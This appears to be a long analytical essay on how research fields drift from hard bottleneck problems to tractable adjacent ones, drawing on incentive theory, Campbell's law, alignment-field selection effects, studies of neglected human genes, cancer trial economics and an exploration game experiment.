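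The contractor divides effort between qualities that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail (t₁), and something measurable, such as finishing on time (t₂). The homeowner pays a wage of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The burden of the work on the contractor depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. Contractors do not mind working up to some total, t̄, and need a bonus only to go beyond it. The job's value to the homeowner rises with both kinds of effort, but it is zero when t₁ is zero, even if the contractor finishes on time.

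If α is greater than zero, only hours spent on t₂ earn a bonus, although hours spent on t₁ are equally tiring. The contractor therefore puts every hour into t₂, and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the contractor works t̄ hours and, being indifferent about how to divide them, is willing to do so as the homeowner prefers. The homeowner therefore does best by paying a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof does not require the contractor to cheat or to dislike risk.

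The same model applies to a researcher in the contractor's place, with work on the bottleneck problem as t₁ and work on the adjacent problem as t₂. Suppose she is happy to work 40 hours a week, but needs a reward of one unit to work a 41st hour, two units for a 42nd, and so on. On a fixed salary she works 40 hours and will gladly spend 30 of them on the bottleneck problem if her funder asks. If the funder adds a reward of five units for each hour that goes into countable papers, she works 45 hours and spends all of them on the adjacent problem, so her paper count rises while her work on the bottleneck problem stops.

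Transfer plays no part in her decision because it does not affect her pay. The pull condition therefore follows from ordinary incentives and does not require confusion or bad faith.

The third premise is open to doubt, however. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered tasks that make each other easier. In that case, rewarding the measured task can increase effort on the unmeasured one. A laboratory that learns to isolate destructive immune cells from mice may find it easier to isolate them from human tissue. If so, a funder who counts mouse papers could also be helping to solve the bottleneck problem. The skeptic's argument holds only if the problems mostly compete for time, which will vary from field to field.

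### Honest papers and honest counts

Tractability substitution does not require anything to be corrupt. Every paper may be true and the funder's count of papers may be exact, even though the task has changed. An auditor who looks into a police department's clearance rate may be able to find complaints that officers failed to record, but one who checks a laboratory's forty papers on mice may find that they are all sound.

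This reply is sound, but it answers only half of Campbell's law. Campbell also gave examples in which the numbers were accurate. When managers at an employment office rated their staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming." The placements could all be real, but the staff had moved to a more tractable problem and got credit for it. Creaming looks very much like tractability substitution, and Campbell described it as an effect of using an indicator.

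Much of the objection therefore holds. When researchers shift their effort because funders reward a count, Campbell's law explains why, and "tractability substitution" mainly describes where the effort went. But two parts of tractability substitution do not follow from Campbell's law.

One difference is whether people credit the work as progress on the mission. The homeowner in the model knows that punctuality is not quality and so chooses a fixed wage. Research funders who reward papers may sincerely believe that the papers are progress on the mission, and if so, they see no gap between the two.

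Another difference is that people can shift to a different problem even when nobody is measuring their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a similar case, in which workers are tempted by private business such as personal telephone calls. A worker gets a benefit v(t) from spending time t on a private task, and continues until another hour on it is worth no more than another hour of paid work, which happens when v′(t) = α. The smaller the bonus for the main job, the more time goes to private business. With no bonus, the worker continues until more time on the private task brings no further benefit or the day runs out. A researcher who works on an adjacent problem because she enjoys it is in much the same position, except that her funder thinks she is doing the main job.

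The two explanations call for opposite remedies. A fixed salary should bring researchers back if the paper count is drawing them away, but it gives them more room to pursue the adjacent problem if they find that problem attractive in itself. In the model, the employer deals with private business by forbidding some tasks, and forbids more of them when performance in the main job is hard to measure. The forbidden tasks are not always the least valuable ones, since a valuable task can also attract too much attention. By this reasoning, a funder might have to limit work on a worthwhile adjacent problem because researchers like it so much.

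A funder could test for this difference by not counting papers for ten years and guaranteeing everyone's salary. If researchers return to the bottleneck problem, the skeptic was right about that field. If they stay where they are, the count probably wasn't what kept them there. The result would be hard to interpret, because researchers who may later need a job elsewhere still have reason to publish, and those who stay may have found that the bottleneck problem is hopeless.

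Campbell's law is about quantitative indicators that people use to make decisions, and the admiration of colleagues is not one of them. If any reward counted as an indicator, the law would mean only that people do what they find rewarding, which is true but does not help a funder decide what to change.

### Four cases

An example of Merton's goal displacement would be a safety inspector who works through a sixty-item checklist in a chemistry building each month. One month he finds a new solvent stored next to a heater. The checklist is older than the solvent and does not mention it, so he ticks all sixty boxes and leaves. He has no numerical target, and he has not moved to an easier problem, since he is still inspecting the same building. Adding the solvent to the checklist would remove this hazard but not the next unlisted one. It would help more to let inspectors act on whatever looks dangerous,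 and to make sure that doing so does not damage their careers.

Suppose a team is building software to find tumors in medical scans, and its funder renews the grant according to the software's score on a benchmark, a fixed test of 1,000 scans from one hospital. The team adjusts the software until it relies on marks that this hospital's scanner leaves on images of the sickest patients. The score rises from 82% to 96%, but on scans from other hospitals it stays at 82%. This is an example of Campbell's law. Campbell described a similar case, an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught underachieving children and were paid according to the children's test gains. The contractors taught the answers to specific test questions, and an outside evaluator found out. The software team also needs an outside evaluator, with scans the team has never seen. Those scans would not help, though,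 if the software worked well but the mission depended on tumors too small to appear on any scan.

In the third case, a donor gives ten physicists salaries for life to find a way of warning cities about earthquakes. They have no procedures to follow, reports to write or targets to meet. Within a few years they are all studying rows of blocks joined by springs, which stick and slip somewhat as rock does along a fault. This toy problem is simple enough to understand completely, and it may have been a sensible place to start. They prove many elegant results. Then a colleague shows that almost nothing about real faults can be learned from the blocks, but the physicists carry on because the work is going so well. The donor still tells visitors that a warning system is getting closer.

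That is tractability substitution, and neither Merton's rules nor Campbell's indicator explains it. The physicists already have the fixed salaries that would remove the distortion in the contractor model, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with their proofs. The donor could reserve some posts for work on real faults and ask every few years what the blocks have helped anyone to predict. Holmstrom and Milgrom give some support for separate posts. They found that employers do best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker incentives for the second. They warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, but work on blocks and work on real faults seem easy enough to split.

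A hypothetical diabetes program could have all three problems at once. Its founders wrote a protocol that requires staff to treat mice at four weeks of age, and staff follow it although they know that patients seek help much later in the disease. Its funder renews grants according to the number of successful treatments, so laboratories report only the batch of mice that did best. The founders meant half of the 32 researchers to study human tissue, but 30 now work on mice, and the program still promises a cure in its fundraising letters.

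A new director could deal with these problems one at a time. She could let staff change the protocol so that they can treat older mice and learn more from each experiment. She could also pay an outside laboratory to repeat the reported successes, which might remove many of them from the count. But 30 of her 32 researchers would still be working on mice. She would still have to find out how much the mouse work helps patients and, if it helps very little, move researchers to human tissue. The earlier fixes might make this harder, because the mouse work would look more trustworthy and the funder would have less reason to question it.

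The table compares these failures. Failed surrogates have a separate column because they can occur without rigid rules or rewards tied to a number.

| | Goal displacement | Campbell's law | Failed surrogate | Tractability substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost | The purpose behind the rules | The meaning of the number, or the quality of the activity it tracks | The expected benefit to patients or other beneficiaries | Work on the bottleneck problem |
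| What replaces it | Following the rules | Raising the number | Improving a stand-in outcome | Results on an adjacent problem |
| What drives it | Discipline, secure careers and pride of craft | Decisions and rewards that depend on the number | A mistaken belief that changing the stand-in will change the real outcome | A steady supply of results, whatever the transfer |
| Is an indicator needed? | No | Yes | Yes, but nobody has to be rewarded for it | No, though rewarding one can cause the shift |
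| What an observer would see | Correct procedure and neglected hazards | A rising score that an independent check does not confirm, or neglect of whatever the score leaves out | A better stand-in and an unchanged or worse real outcome | Sound results, few people on the bottleneck problem, and little change when transfer proves poor |
| Which remedy fits | Freedom to depart from the rules when they defeat their purpose | Outside checks, fresh tests and weaker rewards for the number | Trials that measure the real outcome | Posts reserved for the bottleneck problem and regular tests of transfer |

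## How selection, avoidance and career rewards produce the shift

The earthquake physicists had salaries for life, but most researchers must produce results every few years to keep their funding. This pressure can concentrate a field on an adjacent problem without anyone deciding that it should. Some researchers also give up on a hard problem long before a funder asks for results. In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described both processes in *The Field of AI Alignment* to explain why, in his view, most of his field works on problems that are merely easy. Both processes would apply equally well to diabetes or fusion research, so we can judge his explanations without deciding whether he is right about alignment.

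### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth imagines two recent graduates who each get a short grant. One works on "eliciting latent knowledge," the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is not making progress, and moves into technical work on AI governance. The other works on "debate," in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

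She might instead have kept trying until she burned out, or her funders might have noticed, again correctly, that she had produced nothing. In each version, the researcher on the easy problem stays while the one on the hard problem leaves. Wentworth thinks the debate researcher has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but he notes that selection would favor people on easy problems even if those were the right problems to work on.

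A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 25 people start on a hard problem and 25 on an easy one in every funding cycle. Funders renew the grants of 20% of the people on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one, and anyone who loses a grant leaves the field. If N people work on a problem and the renewal rate is r, then (1 − r)N leave each cycle. The number of people stops changing when departures equal arrivals, so (1 − r)N = 25, or N = 25/(1 − r). This gives 25/0.8, or about 31 people, for the hard problem and 25/0.2, or 125, for the easy one.

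| Funding cycle | People on the hard problem | People on the easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 3 | 31 | 61 | 66% |
| 5 | 31 | 84 | 73% |
| 10 | 31 | 112 | 78% |
| Long run | 31 | 125 | 80% |

Newcomers still divide evenly between the two problems, and nobody has changed their mind about which one matters.

The imbalance is much greater among experienced people. In the long run, about 51 of the 125 people on the easy problem are in their fifth cycle or later. On the hard problem the average is 0.05, so in most years nobody there has that much experience. Experienced people review proposals and supervise students, so a newcomer to the hard problem would have no senior colleague to learn from, and the reviewers would all have made their careers on the easy problem.

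The field would settle at these numbers whether every result on the easy problem helped with the hard one or none did. So if four-fifths of a field's people work on an easy problem, we may suspect that funders have been renewing grants based on results, but we can't tell from this whether the field is wasting its time.

The example also suggests that recruitment alone is an inefficient remedy. To keep the two groups equal at these renewal rates, the field would need 40 newcomers a cycle on the hard problem and 10 on the easy one, because people on the hard problem last only 1.25 cycles on average. Raising the hard problem's renewal rate to 50% would increase its numbers from 31 to 50 without any extra recruits. Wentworth would raise the rate by recruiting different people. He thinks someone with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc can often find a way into the core problems of alignment,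 and such a person would have results to show at renewal time.

Selection can work on ideas as well as people. Wentworth describes a hypothetical head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build highly capable AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two respected thinkers. One says alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's account can be read, with some stretching, as sometimes permitting a race. The executive adopts the permissive account, and an even more convenient version spreads through his company. Wentworth leaves open whether the executive is cynical or just good at persuading himself. In either case, a patron can decide which theory a large group of researchers works from without any of them having to abandon the other one.

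### Turning away from a blank wall

Wentworth doubts that selection is the whole explanation, because he thinks individual newcomers also drift toward easier problems. His example is Carol, who has begun to read about latent knowledge but doesn't yet understand it well. She notices that relying on sensors to monitor an AI system could be dangerous if the sensors had been tampered with. In the worst case nobody would notice the failure, so nobody could learn from it and try again. Carol briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors at all, which Wentworth considers her first thought about the core of the problem. She sees no place to start, and within a few seconds she turns back to something easier.

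In this model, Carol turns away from the hard problem by reflex, and the justification comes afterward. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that work on an easier version will still make useful progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which can then help with the harder problem. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. If someone argues her out of one justification, she will quickly find another.

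Carol spent a few seconds on the problem, whereas the graduate who left for governance spent months on it and could explain why she hadn't been able to solve it. But Carol did briefly see the harder question, which the students in the Tom W. experiment did not.

The model is hard to test from what people say. An honest researcher using an easier version of a problem as a stepping stone would say much the same as Carol, and might be right. If every argument for easier work can count as a rationalization, no argument can show that the researcher had a good reason. Wentworth accepts that he is speculating about other people's minds, and that many of those people would call his account unfair.

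He has little evidence to answer this difficulty. He mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt. They "apparently" showed the first of Carol's habits very reliably, adding an assumption and then insisting that the puzzle had no solution without it. He gives no counts, and unlike these puzzles, a bottleneck problem may have no known solution. One reviewer on the forum where the essay appeared dismissed this kind of writing as "armchair psychologizing" about the failings of one's opponents, though another found the account of flinching insightful.

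### Two thousand genes out of twenty thousand

Human genetics offers field evidence because it is unusually easy to see which genes researchers have not studied. Since 2001 they have had a nearly complete list of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Yet scientists actively study only about 2,000 of them, according to earlier studies by other laboratories cited in *Human Genes*, Northwestern University's summary of work by its own researchers.

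For *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues compiled 430 features of each gene from 36 data sources, including its length, how much protein the body makes from it and how strongly that protein repels water. They trained a machine-learning model on 90% of the 12,948 genes with complete data and used it to predict the number of publications about the other 10%, repeating this at least 400 times with different random splits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model put the genes in exactly the right order. A model using only 15 of the features reached 0.61.

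Scientists had already suspected that all fifteen features affect how easily a gene can be studied by traditional methods. A protein that is abundant in many tissues, for instance, is easier to detect. But some of the features measure how badly people fare without a working copy of the gene, which reflects the gene's importance as well as how easy it is to study. So the model's success does not show that ease alone guided researchers.

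A gene's research history also mattered. The 16% of genes that scientists had published on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Adding the year of first publication to the model raised the correlation to 0.75. Stoeger told The New York Times (2018) that people who study familiar genes have a head start over those who must first make the tools to study others. In this field, a gene therefore becomes more tractable partly because people have already worked on it.

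Importance alone does not seem to explain why some genes are studied so much more than others. Heavily studied genes were around three to five times more likely to show genetic signs of importance, which Stoeger and colleagues contrasted with a 13-fold difference in attention between the least and most studied genes. That comparison is rough, because sorting genes by attention guarantees a large gap in attention. Their analysis of spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides stronger evidence. A model using the features of genes and the dates of early work on related genes in other species predicted NIH spending per gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that describe known links to disease raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Because researchers discover disease links partly by studying a gene, these results should, if anything,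 overstate how much the links guided spending.

They also compared the later careers of scientists who did not yet lead their own research groups, based on how much attention the genes in their papers had already received. They counted someone as a group leader, or principal investigator, after two papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. Scientists who had written about the least studied fifth of genes were less likely to become principal investigators. Those who had written about the middle fifth did almost as well as those who had written about the most studied fifth, so the disadvantage fell mainly on people working on the most obscure genes. According to Northwestern University, they were 50% less likely to become independent researchers.

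This is close to what the selection model requires, though it is a correlation. Students who work on obscure genes may join smaller laboratories or have weaker connections, and some may leave for industry because they prefer it. But if the penalty is real, and equal numbers of students start on obscure and familiar genes, two-thirds of the next generation of laboratory heads would be people who had worked on familiar genes, and they would choose the problems for the students after them.

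Newcomers to genetics, unlike those in the invented example, apparently do not start out evenly divided. In publications from NIH training grants, 5% of the genes accounted for about half of the work, roughly as in the literature as a whole. Publications from grants for exploratory and innovative research were similarly concentrated. Supervisors may be assigning familiar genes to their students, in which case the uneven entry would result from earlier selection. Students may also have chosen those genes because of the prospects they offered. Amaral, one of the researchers, favored an explanation based on incentives, telling The New York Times that "all the rewards are set up" for studying what others have already studied well.

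It is uncertain how much of this is a mistake. *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018), a commentary on the study, called the pattern the streetlight effect but warned against abandoning the familiar genes. As a graduate student, Dunham had worked on the genes for complement C4, an immune protein whose function then seemed well established. Nearly 30 years later, other scientists showed that variation in the same genes plays a causal role in schizophrenia. Charuchandra's *Scientists Play Favorites with Studying Human Genes. Here's Why* quotes the geneticist Jay Shendure, who thought that spending equal effort on every gene would make no sense, but that something was clearly wrong.

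However, difficulty no longer explains all of the neglect. Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help plan an experiment for 83% of the genes with less than one full publication's worth of research. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and appeared often in large experiments. Yet nobody followed it up until shortly before their study, when researchers found that it helps regulate the junctions between cells.

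### What authors leave out of their papers

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson et al., 2024) later examined where researchers drop little-studied genes. Modern methods can test thousands of genes at once, and each experiment produces a list of "hits," genes that respond or are associated with a disease. The study compared the hits from 909 such studies with the genes named in their titles or abstracts. It considered whether little-studied genes rarely turn up as hits, whether authors ignore them when they do, and whether later scientists fail to follow them up.

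Little-studied genes often turned up in experiments. In 148 studies that measured gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits at least once, and as a group they had received about as much previous attention as human genes in general. The authors mentioned only 161 of them in titles and abstracts, and those 161 were much better studied. Authors who cited these studies named 692 of the hits and favored well-studied genes to a similar degree. Little-studied genes were therefore lost mainly between finishing the experiment and reporting it.

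An abstract has room for only a few genes, and 18,295 is nearly every gene there is, so the small number named is expected. Which genes the authors picked matters more. Titles and abstracts are an imperfect sign of attention, and Richardson and colleagues could not tell which step between the experiment and the article was responsible for the choice. For example, an author may have tried to follow up an obscure hit and failed because no suitable antibody existed. Of 45 factors that might influence the choice, 33 were significantly associated with it. The number of earlier articles about a gene was among the most informative, as was whether a laboratory could order a ready-made copy of the gene from a large catalog.

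These results fit the selection model less well. The same scientists who found the obscure genes left them out, and no funder had replaced anyone in between. The scientists may have done so out of a reflex like Carol's, or because they sensibly judged that they lacked the tools.

Authors may also have avoided naming obscure genes because they feared for the paper's reception, though that fear appears to be out of date. Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, articles about less-studied genes have typically received more citations. For large-scale experiments they found no significant difference, so authors had little to gain or lose by naming an obscure gene. *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022) similarly reports that since the mid-2000s, papers that introduce a gene new to the literature have been twice as likely to become highly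 cited as papers that mention only older genes. Even so, work on new genes has become a small fraction of research on human genes.

Obscure genes are good for citations and bad for careers, possibly because citation averages include only published papers. A student who spends three years on an unknown gene and gets no result does not lower the average, although her career may be over. Stoeger and Amaral also found that since 2010 much larger teams have written the papers on new genes, and a junior member of a large team may get little of the credit. Selection can work as in the invented example even if researchers on the hard problem produce excellent results, as long as they produce fewer of them per grant.

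Much research on genes is basic biology with no stated practical goal, so it often fails the first condition for tractability substitution. Research on Alzheimer's disease is closer to a mission. An NIH program identified a set of genes as promising targets for treating the disease, and according to Richardson and colleagues, 44% of them have never appeared in the title or abstract of a publication about it. That shows where the effort went, but not whether researchers would have made the same choices if they had known how little would transfer.

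Funders may be able to change the pattern. Stoeger and Amaral cite evidence that in recent years the NIH has given disproportionate support to research on new gene targets, compared with other funders. The NIH now has a program for little-studied genes and has begun to offer grants restricted to them.

### Cancers that take too long to study

Drug companies can favor a problem for reasons other than its importance, because quick results pay better. This can happen without the discomfort that leads people to avoid hard problems, and the companies that fund clinical trials are rarely newcomers waiting for a first renewal. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer, where the speed of a result depends heavily on how ill the patients are. To win approval in the United States, a company usually has to show that its drug helps people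 live longer. A survival benefit appears quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but the trial has to go on much longer if most would live for a decade.

In prostate cancer, for example, a private company paid for a trial that took three years, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for one that took 18. The shorter trial tested a treatment for cancer that had spread and followed patients for a median of 12.8 months. The longer one tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years. Patents add to the disadvantage of long trials, because a US patent lasts 20 years from filing and companies usually file before testing begins. A company that filed on the first day of the trial would have 17 years of patent-protected sales left after the shorter trial and two after the longer one.

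Budish, Roin and Williams matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival data. There were nearly 12,000 trials for metastatic cancers, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, compared with just over 6,000 for localized cancers, which had a rate of about 70%. More than 17,000 trials enrolled people whose cancer had returned, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. According to The Journalist's Resource, research investment was 8.7% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival, after adjusting for life-years lost.

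Early cancers may attract less research because they offer fewer scientific openings, or because there is more demand for drugs against the deadliest cancers. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues turned to leukemias and lymphomas, where regulators accept blood-cell counts as a surrogate endpoint. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that a trial for a less deadly blood cancer therefore need not last longer than one for a deadlier form. If a shortage of scientific openings explained the general pattern, less deadly blood cancers should also have attracted less research, but they did not. Blood cancers differ from solid tumors in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but it makes a shortage of scientific openings a much less likely explanation.

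Budish and colleagues then compared privately and publicly funded trials. Any funder might reasonably prefer a project that finishes sooner, since patients benefit sooner, and publicly funded trials did fall by 8.6% for each ten-point increase in survival. Privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%, which suggests that companies respond to delay more than the benefit to patients would justify. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The researchers estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays.

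That figure rests on an extrapolation from blood cancers to all other cancers, and a statistician has also questioned the trial data. Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry is a non-random subset of trials because it includes only those sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, and he recommends against using it for policy. He prefers the official US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which began only in 1999 and so cannot cover most of the same period. In his sample of industry trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, 2.3% were for prevention and 90.1% for treatment. Prevention trials are therefore probably scarce, but his figures do not test the relationship between survival and investment. He also found that only about 54% of the late-stage trials in his sample measured survival, so the link between a patient's prospects and the length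 of a trial may be weaker than the prostate example suggests.

Accepting more surrogate endpoints is a possible remedy, but a risky one, because surrogates can fail, as one did in the heart drug trial. Budish, Roin and Williams assume in their model an ideal surrogate that moves exactly with the real outcome, and they warn that an invalid one could attract investment without helping anyone. In blood cancers, the extra research does appear to have improved survival.

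A company that chooses a late-stage drug has not substituted an easier goal for its own, since its goal is profit and the patients it treats are as ill as it says. The study is still useful here because it separates speed from other reasons for choosing a problem. It also describes a third way for effort to shift, in which people foresee which work will produce results in time and choose it from the start. A graduate student with a four-year fellowship can make the same calculation.

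### Following people instead of counting projects

Of Wentworth's two models, selection has the better evidence. People who worked on the least studied genes went on to lead laboratories less often, but the career data cannot show that the choice of gene caused the difference, and nobody has measured renewal rates for hard and easy problems within one mission. Avoidance is difficult to observe because it happens privately and within a few seconds. Researchers would omit the same genes whether they were avoiding hard problems or had thought carefully and decided that they lacked the antibodies.

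Another finding suggests that selection among people cannot be the only cause. COVID-19 was a new disease, and results were urgently needed. Yet according to *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, researchers ignored human genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, unless those genes were already better studied than most. Research on COVID-19 was too new for unsuccessful researchers to have left it. However, the people who entered it came from older fields and brought tools and habits that selection might have shaped. The analysis was also done before researchers had much time for follow-up work.

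Tracking individuals could show whether selection or avoidance is happening, but counting how many people work on each problem cannot. Suppose 25 people start on a hard problem, and only five are still working on it two years later. Under selection, most of the other 20 will have left the field, usually after a funder turned them down or a long attempt failed. Under avoidance, most of the 20 will still be in the field, working on something easier, and they will have moved before any funder made a decision.

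The timing alone would not prove avoidance, because a person can move early for good reasons. Asking each of the 20 to write a page on what makes the hard problem hard would help tell the two apart. The graduate who left for governance did so because she understood the difficulty, so she could write this page well, but Carol could not. When researchers switch, they could also write down what evidence would bring them back, and a funder could check whether they return if that evidence arrives.

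An experiment would provide stronger evidence. A funder could take 50 newcomers who all want to work on the hard problem and randomly assign 25 to six years of guaranteed support without interim review and the rest to ordinary two-year grants. If selection through funding is the main cause, most of the guaranteed group should stay with the problem while the other group shrinks. If avoidance is the main cause, both groups should drift to easier work at about the same rate. The guaranteed group could also drift because they worry about their next job. Asking those who left when and why they stopped would help distinguish avoidance from career worry, at least for those who had worked on the problem long enough to know.

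Both processes could easily operate at once, and would then reinforce each other. In the invented example, suppose ten of the 25 people who would have started on the hard problem switch to the easy one before their first application. The hard problem then settles at about 19 people and the easy one at 175, so the easy problem's share rises from 80% to 90%. A funder with ordinary records would see only that 35 newcomers a cycle had applied to work on the easy problem and 15 on the hard one, because grant applications rarely mention problems that the applicant briefly considered and dropped. The funder could add a question about those problems to the form.

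## Why a promising lead can stop the search: a model, a laboratory game and gene data

A field can neglect its best options even if none of its researchers worry about their careers or avoid hard problems. Suppose every researcher wants only to find the best answer, knows the odds and reasons correctly. If one decent answer is already available, each of them may do better by working on it and hoping that somebody else looks further, but if they all do this, nobody looks further.

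In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of how a promising lead can stop the search, tested it in a laboratory game, and then looked for the effect in forty years of research on disease genes. The National Bureau of Economic Research released the study as a working paper, without peer review, and a revised version in June 2025. The paper won a conference prize that year, but the March 2026 CV of Tranchero, one of its four authors, still lists it as submitted rather than published (Tranchero, 2026).

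The paper uses "streetlight effect" in a narrower sense than the one in the joke. Its searchers crowd around an option because earlier data showed it was fairly good, even though they know there may be a better one elsewhere.

### Five projects and five players

In the model, players choose among projects over two periods. Each project pays a low, medium or high amount. Players know how likely each amount is, but not which project pays what. They choose in turn and can see what the others have picked. After the first period, everyone learns what each chosen project pays, and then they choose again. Several players can take the same project and each receive its full value, much as many laboratories can build on one published finding.

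Hoelzemann and colleagues give an example with five players and five projects. Each project pays 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2, so an unexplored project is worth 3.6 on average.

If the players know nothing at the start, they give up nothing by exploring, because all five projects look alike. They spread out across all five and earn an average of 3.6 each. In the second period, they all move to the best project they found. The chance that at least one project pays 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the best of the five is worth about 11.0 on average. Over the two periods, each player can expect about 14.6.

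Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project pays 6. A player who explores a different one gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 in the first period. She gains a 20% chance of finding a project that pays 9 more in the second period, which is worth 1.8. Every player therefore expects to lose by exploring, so all five take the known project twice and earn 12 each. The chance of finding a project that pays 15 falls from 67% to zero.

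Her calculation leaves out the other four players. If she explored alone, she would lose 0.6 on average, but each of the others would gain 1.8, because they would see her result and could follow her to a better project. The group would gain 6.6 overall. The others could cover her loss by paying her 0.15 each and still keep most of their gain, but players in the model cannot talk to one another or make payments.

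### When knowing more does harm

For a known medium project to leave the group worse off, two conditions must hold. Call the three payoffs L, M and H, their probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the number of projects n. Let V be the average value of an untouched project and B the average value of the best of n untouched projects:

V = p₁L + p₂M + p₃H

B = p₁ⁿL + [(1 − p₃)ⁿ − p₁ⁿ]M + [1 − (1 − p₃)ⁿ]H

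The conditions are then:

1. M − V > p₃(H − M). What a player gives up by exploring exceeds what she can expect to gain from it.
2. 2M < V + B. Taking the medium project twice pays less than players would average if they had known nothing.

In the example, both conditions hold only if the medium payoff is between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, players explore despite the lead, and above it, the safe income makes up for the missed discoveries. If the medium payoff stays at 6 and we change only how often projects pay 15 instead of 0, the probability of a high payoff has to be between about 14% and 22.5%. So the harm occurs only under fairly specific circumstances, and to apply the result, a funder would need to know the odds much better than funders usually do.

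The second condition is stricter than it may look. With a medium payoff of 9, the group would be better off than if it had known nothing, but it would gain more by sending one player to explore. Herding can therefore waste opportunities even at payoffs well outside the range where information does net harm.

In the model, learning what a project pays lowers earnings only when the news is moderately good, so the model doesn't imply that information is harmful in general. If one of the five projects pays 6 and nobody knows it, the players try everything and earn about 15.4 each on average. Learning about that project lowers that average by 3.4. If the project pays 0 instead, learning this raises average earnings from 12.8 to 13.5, because nobody wastes a turn on it. If it pays 15, learning this raises them from 20.9 to 30. Across all three possibilities, learning the value of one randomly chosen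 project raises average earnings from 14.6 to 16.6.

### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues turned the model into an online game and registered their plans in advance. In December 2024, they recruited 180 people from a student pool at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics. Each person played 20 rounds in groups of five, for a total of 720 rounds across all groups. Players couldn't communicate, and the groups changed every five rounds.

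Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, respectively. In some rounds, the software showed everyone the gem in one mountain before play began. Players earned a fee plus their winnings from one randomly selected round, so they had reason to take every round seriously.

In 480 of the rounds, any number of players could take the same gem at full value. The raw results were as follows.

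| Gem shown at the start | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Success in finding a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that showing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5%. Showing a ruby also reduced the share of hidden mountains that players explored by 39 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that saw a ruby earned more than uninformed groups in the first period but fell behind by a larger amount in the second. Showing a topaz had no clear effect.

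The players herded less than the model predicts. Under the model, nobody explores another mountain once a ruby is in view, but groups explored almost half of them. Attitudes to risk explain part of this. The least risk-averse quarter of players were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to pass up the ruby in the first period. Misunderstanding probably explains little, since players who made more mistakes on a comprehension quiz showed no reliable difference in behavior. Players' willingness to explore did not change noticeably over the 20 rounds.

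The game is strong evidence that a good lead can stop people from exploring, because the software varied only what players knew. But the players had a printed list of odds, and they could explore any mountain in one turn. Researchers looking for the cause of a disease may not know whether there is anything better to find, and an attempt can take years.

### When latecomers get nothing

Players herd partly because latecomers receive the full payoff. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore added rivalry, a limit on how many players can profit from one project. If the limit is three, a fourth player who takes the same project earns nothing.

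In the worked example, if at most three of the five players can work on the known project, the remaining two explore two other projects, and the chance that they find one that pays 15 rises from zero to 36%. With a limit of one, four players have to explore, and the chance rises to 59%.

The laboratory results changed in the same direction. With a limit of three, showing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 points, about half the original effect, and the chance of finding a diamond by 24 points. It no longer had a clear effect on earnings. With a limit of one, players spread over all the mountains whether or not they had seen a ruby. But only 30 people, in three sessions, played each of these versions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

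Greater rivalry can leave players worse off. In the example, a limit of one cuts average earnings from 12 to about 8.2, because only one player can profit from a discovery. Research funders may be able to avoid this loss, since they can reserve credit for whoever finds something first while leaving everyone free to use it. Giving one laboratory all the credit for a cure, for example, does not reduce the number of patients it helps.

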